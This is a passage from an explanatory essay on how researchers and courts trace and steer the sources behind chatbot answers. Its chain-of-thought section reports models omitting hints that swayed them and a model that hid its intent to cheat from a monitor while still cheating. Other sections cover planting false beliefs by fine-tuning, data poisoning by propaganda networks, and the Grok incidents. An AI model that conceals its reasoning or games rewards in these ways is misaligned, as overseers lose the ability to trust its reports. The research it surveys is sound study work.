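Abbas and colleagues measured how well such methods identify claims from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Removing all the passages and comparing the model's probabilities at the exact position of the disputed number scored between 0.70 and 0.88.

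Even that comparison mostly measures whether the model can produce a value from memory, not whether it did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passages. When the researchers used the scores to flag suspicious claims, at best 45% of the flagged claims had come from memory, so most warnings to readers would have been false alarms.

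Readers cannot run these tests, and most do not open the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented at a 2025 AI conference, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

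In one experiment, random citations raised participants' trust, but relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, although they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the address. Even the relevant citations were unfaithful. The researchers found them by searching the web for the finished answer, so the cited pages had not influenced what the chatbot wrote.

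### What a model writes about its reasoning

A chain of thought can contain more information than a citation, such as comparisons between sources and reasons for preferring one. But models' stated source preferences do not always match their behaviour, and the J-space experiments suggest that a model cannot report everything it computes. Researchers therefore need to test whether the written reasons influenced the model's choice of sources.

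In one common test, researchers add a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, to a multiple-choice question. If the model chooses the hinted answer, they check whether it mentions the hint. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on models including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the models often left out the hint that had influenced them, and for some types of hint they mentioned it as little as 25% of the time.

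Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

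Where models mentioned a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases. The share of cases with the hint only in the chain of thought also varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

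These figures have two weaknesses. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", so a chain of thought that mentions a hint only to dismiss it counts as acknowledging it. He also included every wrong answer that matched the hint, though a model might have made some of those mistakes without it. In those cases, leaving out the hint would be honest.

Training can make chains of thought less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention but often continued to cheat, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not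 to train strongly against what a model writes in its chain of thought. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it relied on forum posts, the model might likewise stop mentioning them but continue to use them.

A model may also write down less of its reasoning. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and is harder to monitor. OpenAI told Mills that this was not intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' reasoning to keep getting harder.

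### When written reasoning is informative

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. In Young's test, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, far more often than the answer did. Young also cites the research organisation METR, which argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. A developer looking for signs that a model used a leaked document needs the chain of thought to mention the document, and can investigate its role afterwards.

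Chains of thought should be most reliable when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. Suppose no page gives the bridge's opening year, but one page says it opened 12 years after a great flood and another dates the flood to 1920. The model writes down both facts, adds 12 to 1920 and answers "1932". If it cannot do this internally, the later tokens have to draw on the written steps. The J-space experiments fit this account, since suppressing internal reasoning hurt the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its working.

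When a model learned a date in training, its written reasoning may not affect the date it gives. Young cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to show that a model's answer is sometimes fixed early and that the reasoning it writes afterward no longer affects that answer.

Developers can test the written steps much as they test a cited page. They change "1920" to "1919" in the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. If it now answers "1931", the answer depends on that step. If it still answers "1932", either the step was unnecessary or the model corrected the date from the original page. Developers can distinguish these explanations by changing the date on the page as well.

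Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this in 2023 by shortening, corrupting and rewording chains of thought. They found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A developer who wants to use a chain of thought as evidence of how a model used its sources would therefore have to test it on the same kind of question.

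## How far can anyone steer which sources a model relies on?

Suppose the council's archive proves that the bridge opened in 1931, and the chatbot's developer wants it to stop answering "1932". The developer has six main ways to try to change the answer, and can use most of them without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong date.

| Lever | Reach | Precision | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
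| Blocking pages in the search index | Every answer that uses search | Exact for a page, blunt for a whole website | The chatbot also loses accurate information |
| Changing the system prompt | Every conversation, at once | Good for simple rules, poor for subtle ones | Unrelated answers can change |
| Changing the training data | Future models only | Good for kinds of text, poor for single facts | Other abilities shift |
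| Fine-tuning | One model's parameters | Good for a plausible fact or a general habit | The change can spread to other subjects |
| Editing a stored fact | One association in the parameters | High for the wording used in the edit, lower elsewhere | Damage builds up over many edits |
| Adjusting activations | Every token while the adjustment is on | Can favour documents over memory, but not one page over another | The model may also trust bad documents |

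Blocking is the simplest method. The developer removes the encyclopaedia's page from the index, checks the search records and can restore the page later. However, the tourist website and the model's parameters still give 1932. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that blocking a propaganda website from a chatbot's searches likewise does nothing about text the model has already trained on.

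### Changing what a model accepts as true

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared system prompts with editing and fine-tuning. They tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accept 24 false statements, one at a time. One of these was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

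They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions of the prompt and kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a leading method that changes selected parameters directly. For fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the false statement, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

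The team then gave the models tasks where the statement was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven. The prompted and fine-tuned models usually applied the false temperature, while the edited models often did not. Next, a second model argued against the statement over four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, but the fine-tuned ones mostly defended it with supporting details from the invented documents they were trained on.

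Fine-tuning worked less well for statements that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The opening date of a minor bridge should be easier to change, because little else that the model has learned depends on it.

The method also needed the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each invented document, because without them the model tended to bring up the false statement in answers to unrelated questions. Each fact needs its own training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests an alternative in which a single run trains a model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. The resulting models did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact on some tests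 and fell short on others, but they improved as the training covered more facts.

None of this teaches a model to prefer council records to encyclopaedias. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on contradictory data favoured the more frequent claim, or sources that looked more trustworthy. To change such a preference, a developer would have to train the model on many conflicts between sources, as Schuster and colleagues did to reduce the effect of repetition.

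### Editing a stored fact

Fact editing sounds like the most precise lever. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the usual approach, which treats a table of parameters W in an MLP block as a memory. The table turns a key k, the activation at the last token of the bridge's name, into a value v that later layers use. The editor calculates a new value v* that makes "1931" likely, then changes the table so that k produces v*. In simplified form, the new table is

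W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. But the change also moves the value of any other bridge whose key q overlaps with k, by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀq / kᵀk). If kᵀq / kᵀk is 0.3, that value shifts by 30% of the change intended for the first bridge. Practical methods include corrections to limit this. AlphaEdit, for example, confines the change to directions that the facts it should preserve do not use.

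The editor also has to choose a layer, and the obvious choice is the one that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this choice on 652 facts that the older model GPT-J already knew. They located each fact with causal tracing. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and adding noise to the landmark's name cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and calculated

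tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.60, the effect would be 0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues then edited the facts at nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing had located there.

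The 94.7% may be less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. Edits scored above 96% on average at every other layer. Even so, within most single layers, tracing results had almost no correlation with edit success. A plausible explanation is that an edit can override a stored fact without removing it, so the edit does not have to be made where the fact is stored.

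Later research supports but qualifies the result. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one fixed layer per model usually works nearly as well for editing as the best layer for each fact. In one of the hardest tests, on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the fixed layer scored 0.854, compared with 0.930 for the best layers and 0.682 for tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing closely matched the best layers for editing in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but not in the other (0.33).

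Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing finds the wrong components because it looks for whatever affects the output, including parts that only extract the answer. They instead changed the MLP blocks that add facts to a subject's representation, the early step in recall that Geva and colleagues had described. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions as multiple choice, and the old answers were harder to restore through further training. Understanding the mechanism can therefore help an editor who targets the right step.

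No one knows where an ordinary model stores each fact, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they chose the locations themselves. They trained the personal details of invented people into randomly chosen parameters, using a separate 5% of the parameters for each of six groups, and then tried to erase half of the groups with three existing methods. They scored how well each method singled out the right parameters, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.515 for email addresses, although it suppressed the addresses well.

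The team then trained the models on other people's details and asked for the erased addresses again. The models revealed many of them after erasure with the two weaker methods, and some after erasure with the best existing one. A simple method given the right parameters scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store facts in such a confined way. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) adds that erasing knowledge harms the rest of a model more when the two share more internal structure.

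Edits have also looked better in tests than they are in use. Many tests fed the model the correct earlier tokens as it wrote its answer and stopped it at the right length. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help and used six methods to correct real mistakes by a Llama 2 model. The methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10%. *SCAN* (2026) describes a newer circuit-based method with near-perfect scores after 1,000 edits, so this limit may not last.

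### Adjusting activations

A developer can change a model's activations as it writes, without changing its parameters. The best example for sources is the direction that Minder and colleagues found. Moving the activations along it makes a model rely more on documents or more on memory. If the chatbot had the council's report in its context but still answered "1932" from memory, this adjustment might correct the answer.

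But the adjustment applies to whatever the model is reading, so it would also make the model more likely to repeat a false claim from a propaganda website. More specific adjustments are less dependable. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another, the swaps failed in more than half of the trials in one test.

Some researchers want to use such directions during training to control what a model learns from each text. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives an example in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on mathematical solutions written in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the speech. Blocking the direction for pirate speech in each training update eventually fails, because the model learns to represent the speech in another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms can avoid this problem, but says the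 technique is at an early stage.

### Grok: instructions with unintended effects

In two incidents in 2025, a few lines of instructions changed a chatbot's answers in ways its developer did not expect. In May, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok about a player's statistics.

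xAI explained that someone had changed Grok's prompt on the social network X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed its code review. xAI reversed it and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's prompts. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

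*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in early July, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update from the night before, which it said had accidentally brought back old instructions that stayed in use for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

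To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions, compared the results, and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that the line about tone, although it concerned style, had made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

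xAI could find these lines within days because a prompt is short and easy to test. It did not explain how they produced this effect inside the model. The published prompts were also of limited use to outsiders, since Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in their history.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Its system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. In another user's test, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

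Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it connected itself with xAI and xAI with Musk. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, but it mentioned no experiments this time, so the explanation is less certain than the one for the antisemitic posts. xAI also disclosed that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from its own earlier failure.

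xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. However, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company was also working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests it did not expect the prompt to be enough. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again over racist posts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

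### Goblins: a reward that spread

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" began in training, and OpenAI took months to trace it to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

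Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards better-scoring answers. By comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words, it identified the Nerdy reward as a cause.

Training had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so the reward alone did not explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. It also found many of them in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the habit, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers then reinforced it.

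OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and corrected the training, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant.

The evidence for this explanation is good, though OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it. The investigation was also easier than most questions about sources would be, because anyone can count the word "goblin". Suppose a reward for citing official websites in medical answers also made the model rely more on them in answers about local history. The answers would contain no odd word to count, so the developer would have to suspect the problem before it could design a test.

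### Rewriting pages to be cited

Website owners can try to influence a chatbot's answers by changing their own pages, even though they cannot change its prompt or parameters. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues called this generative engine optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization. They rewrote web pages and measured how prominent each page became in AI-generated answers. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while repeating keywords, an old search engine tactic, did not help.

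The pages in their main experiment were already among the sources given to the model, so in terms of Tannenbaum's formula, the experiment measured only whether a model uses a page that reaches it. The findings of Chen and Koudas and of Resoneo suggest that the earlier step, getting the page to the model, can matter more, since ChatGPT seldom cites low-ranked pages and usually receives only a few lines of each page. If the newspaper adds a quotation from the bridge's engineer halfway down its article, the model may never receive the quotation.

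Experiments by Pradhan and Goley support the idea that once a model has a page's text, a rigorous style makes the model more likely to rely on it, often even when the statistics are impossible. The page's owner can therefore make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. But any advantage may be temporary, since competitors can add statistics too and the developer can change the search system.

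A website's technical details can matter more than its writing. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of websites that spread Chinese state media. Many of their pages use a program in the reader's browser to load the text. Common Crawl doesn't run such programs, so the copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same websites loaded normally, and a Llama model could reproduce one almost word for word.

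### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots by publishing in bulk, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure quoted by the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers.

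In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputes this result. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in the 33% some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

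The study's own test used 13 prompts on four chatbots in April 2025, with repeated runs in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a website in the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda still presented the network as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

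All 34 citations came from the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims, and none from the three about widely debunked ones. If the citations had been spread evenly, about eight would have come from those three. The study attributes the citations mostly to "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, rather than to successful manipulation.

This is good evidence that most users will rarely encounter Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence against manipulation. Someone who wants to influence chatbots could publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and the study acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose. Lawfare also argues that both things happen. The test was small, and because it used chatbots with web search, it could not show what the models had learned in training.

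DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a source of training data, and found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language website in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 articles would make up only about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which contains roughly 2 billion items. DFRLab expects the articles to affect future models, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that a small number of documents can implant a behaviour. But a behaviour that no other text contradicts is easier to implant than a false claim about a war that thousands of newspapers have covered.

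DFRLab tested whether a Llama model had memorised older Russian propaganda rather than Pravda's articles, because the model had finished training before most of those articles appeared. The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may not have memorised them.

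Developers can block Pravda's websites in search and filter them out of training data, but its claims also appear in other sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to posts. A filter that blocks only Pravda's own addresses would miss articles on other sites that repeat its claims.

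### When steering works without an explanation

Developers can steer a model without understanding it when they can observe the effects that matter. They can check that a blocked page no longer reaches the model, and they can test the effect of fine-tuning on a date by asking about the date in many ways. OpenAI removed a bad reward, and xAI removed bad instructions, without knowing which internal steps had turned them into behaviour. Outsiders can also influence answers by trial and error, though they see much less of the result.

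Not understanding the mechanism causes problems when a change to a model has effects where developers are not looking. xAI did not foresee that an instruction about tone would increase the influence of hateful posts, and OpenAI did not foresee that a reward for one personality would change the others. When developers try to remove a fact from a model, such as an address, its answers to ordinary questions can suggest that the address is gone when the parameters still contain it. More testing reduces these risks, but developers can test only for effects they have thought of.

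In the bridge example, the developer could add the council's record to the index, block the encyclopaedia's page and test the question a few hundred times. The chatbot would probably answer "1931" from then on. The developer still would not know why it had answered "1932" before, or how many other bridges have the same problem.

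## Who answers for a statement whose origin cannot be shown?

When a chatbot makes a false statement about a person, that person may want it corrected and want to know where it came from. On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of replying that it lacked the information. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

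OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and argued that correction was impossible, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). It could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but this would have blocked all information about him. When Schrems asked what data OpenAI held on him and where it came from, the company disclosed neither. In June 2024, after the complaint, it sent a fuller reply that noyb still considered incomplete.

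The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected, and Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds on them and where it came from. The right to know the source covers only "any available information", and OpenAI could argue that none is available for a date in a model's parameters. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, says companies can clearly keep records of their training data. Such records would show which pages in the corpus gave a birth date for Schrems, but not which of those pages the answer depended on, because methods for tracing answers to documents are unreliable.

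Someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that its training data does not link information to identities and has no index for finding everything about one person. The company said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but it did not find the complainant's. It also agreed to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The regulator closed the case when the complainant raised no further objection.

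Developers lack an index of the training corpus partly by choice. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so a developer could build something similar and look up "Max Schrems" next to a date. The search would miss pages that refer to him only as an Austrian privacy activist. A tool that gathered everything in the corpus about a named person would also be a privacy risk.

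### A story that nobody wrote

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb (2025), nobody had ever accused him of a crime. However, ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and it was close on the age gap between two of them.

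A wrong birth date may come from a web page with the wrong date, but probably no page told this story about Holmen. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) makes the general point that such statements are new content and do not reproduce errors in the training data. Even perfect tracing might find only texts about Trondheim, Holmen's home town, and reports of other people's crimes. Jansen also argues that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, the story about Holmen should count as personal data, because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact.

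The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. OpenAI could attempt this without finding out why the model produced the story. The company told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The complaint accepts that the newer version, which searches the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

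Both complaints are now with the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has its EU base in Dublin. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the birth date case, still listed it as pending in December 2025. The Norwegian case was pending in November 2026, according to noyb.

The rule that sends such cases to Ireland also led a court to annul a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The authority had accused the company of, among other things, training its models without a legal basis and informing people poorly. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court never examined these accusations. It annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Irish regulator had taken the lead role nine months before the Italian decision. The firm expects the Irish regulator to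 take up the accusations. In these cases, disputes about jurisdiction have delayed an answer at least as much as the model's opacity has.

### What developers have to explain

Laws on explanation differ in whether they require the developer's policy, a description of how the system behaves, or an explanation of its internal mechanism.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. A European Commission template asks them to name large public datasets, describe licensed data in general terms and, for text scraped from the web, list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives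 Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

Such a summary describes a policy. From it, the newspaper could learn that a model's developer had scraped the encyclopaedia, and perhaps the newspaper's own website. It would not list the article about the bridge or show whether the article affected any answer.

Article 86 of the same law gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system, for instance in hiring or lending, for a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone whom a chatbot only describes wrongly has no such right. If an employer rejects an applicant because of that description, the applicant might have the right, but would have to ask the employer, who usually knows less about the model than its developer does. According to Mills, an employer that turns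 a general chatbot into a hiring tool may also take on the duties of a provider.

In 2026, the EU postponed most duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so the right to an explanation may have little practical effect before then. Raposo (2026) says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. The law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

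The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because the company's automated assessment found her credit too weak. Yet the information the company later gave her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

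According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how. An algorithm alone is not a sufficient explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose two late payments gave her a score of 480, below a cutoff of 500, and one late payment would have given her 510. Telling her this would explain the refusal without showing her the formula.

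This is a behavioural account of a single decision. A developer could give a similar one for a chatbot's answer by changing the date on a retrieved page and rerunning the question. The word "actually" means that a plausible story about the decision would not be enough, so a chain of thought would need testing before a company could rely on it. The judges also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

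The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but companies cannot avoid it simply by leaving the final decision to someone else. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court read the GDPR's separate right of access to personal data more narrowly in June 2026, ruling that the general economic statistics in a credit score are not personal data in themselves, as PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports. By the same reasoning, most of what a language model learned from the web would fall outside a person's right of access, even if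 it shaped a statement about them.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners and their approximate size. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and when they collected it. Like the summary of training content required by the EU's AI Act, this description covers the developer's choices but does not show how they affect an answer.

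| Duty | What the developer or user of the system must provide | Kind of account | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, training summary | Main datasets and web domains | Policy | In force for new models |
| California's AB 2013 | High-level description of datasets | Policy | In force |
| GDPR, source of personal data | Whatever is available about where the data came from | Record of origin | In force |
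| GDPR, logic of automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person | Behaviour in one case | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Behaviour in one case | Little practical effect likely before December 2027 |

None of these duties requires explaining the internal steps that led to a result. The Court of Justice even held that a detailed description of every step would fail its test, because the person could not understand it.

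### How courts have dealt with origin and fault

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon learned that the accusation was false and did not publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and that he had suffered no harm.

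The court could decide all this without knowing why the model had produced the accusation. It considered OpenAI's conduct, including its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would make mistakes. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable however careful the company had been.

Opacity may still have helped OpenAI, because someone who claims negligence normally has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the false statement arose. The ruling also gave considerable weight to warnings, which counted in the company's favour under American defamation law. In the Norwegian complaint, however, noyb cites a similar warning, that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", as an admission that OpenAI cannot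 meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

German courts can order a company to stop spreading a false statement without finding the company at fault. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI because Grok had falsely claimed on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. Under this approach, it does not matter whether the claim came from a web page, the model's parameters or both.

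Origin matters more in copyright cases, which depend on copying. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that users were responsible for what they made the chatbot write. The regional court rejected both arguments in November 2025. It compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. It therefore concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and it held OpenAI responsible for both the copies in the model and the answers. OpenAI could still appeal.

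The judges in Munich needed evidence that the lyrics were in the training data and that ChatGPT could reproduce them, but not evidence of which website had supplied the lyrics or which parameters held them. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, but they also disagreed about what it means for parameters to contain a work.

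The newspaper could not use the Munich ruling to claim credit for the year the bridge opened, because copyright protects the wording of its article but not the date.

### Does opacity remove responsibility?

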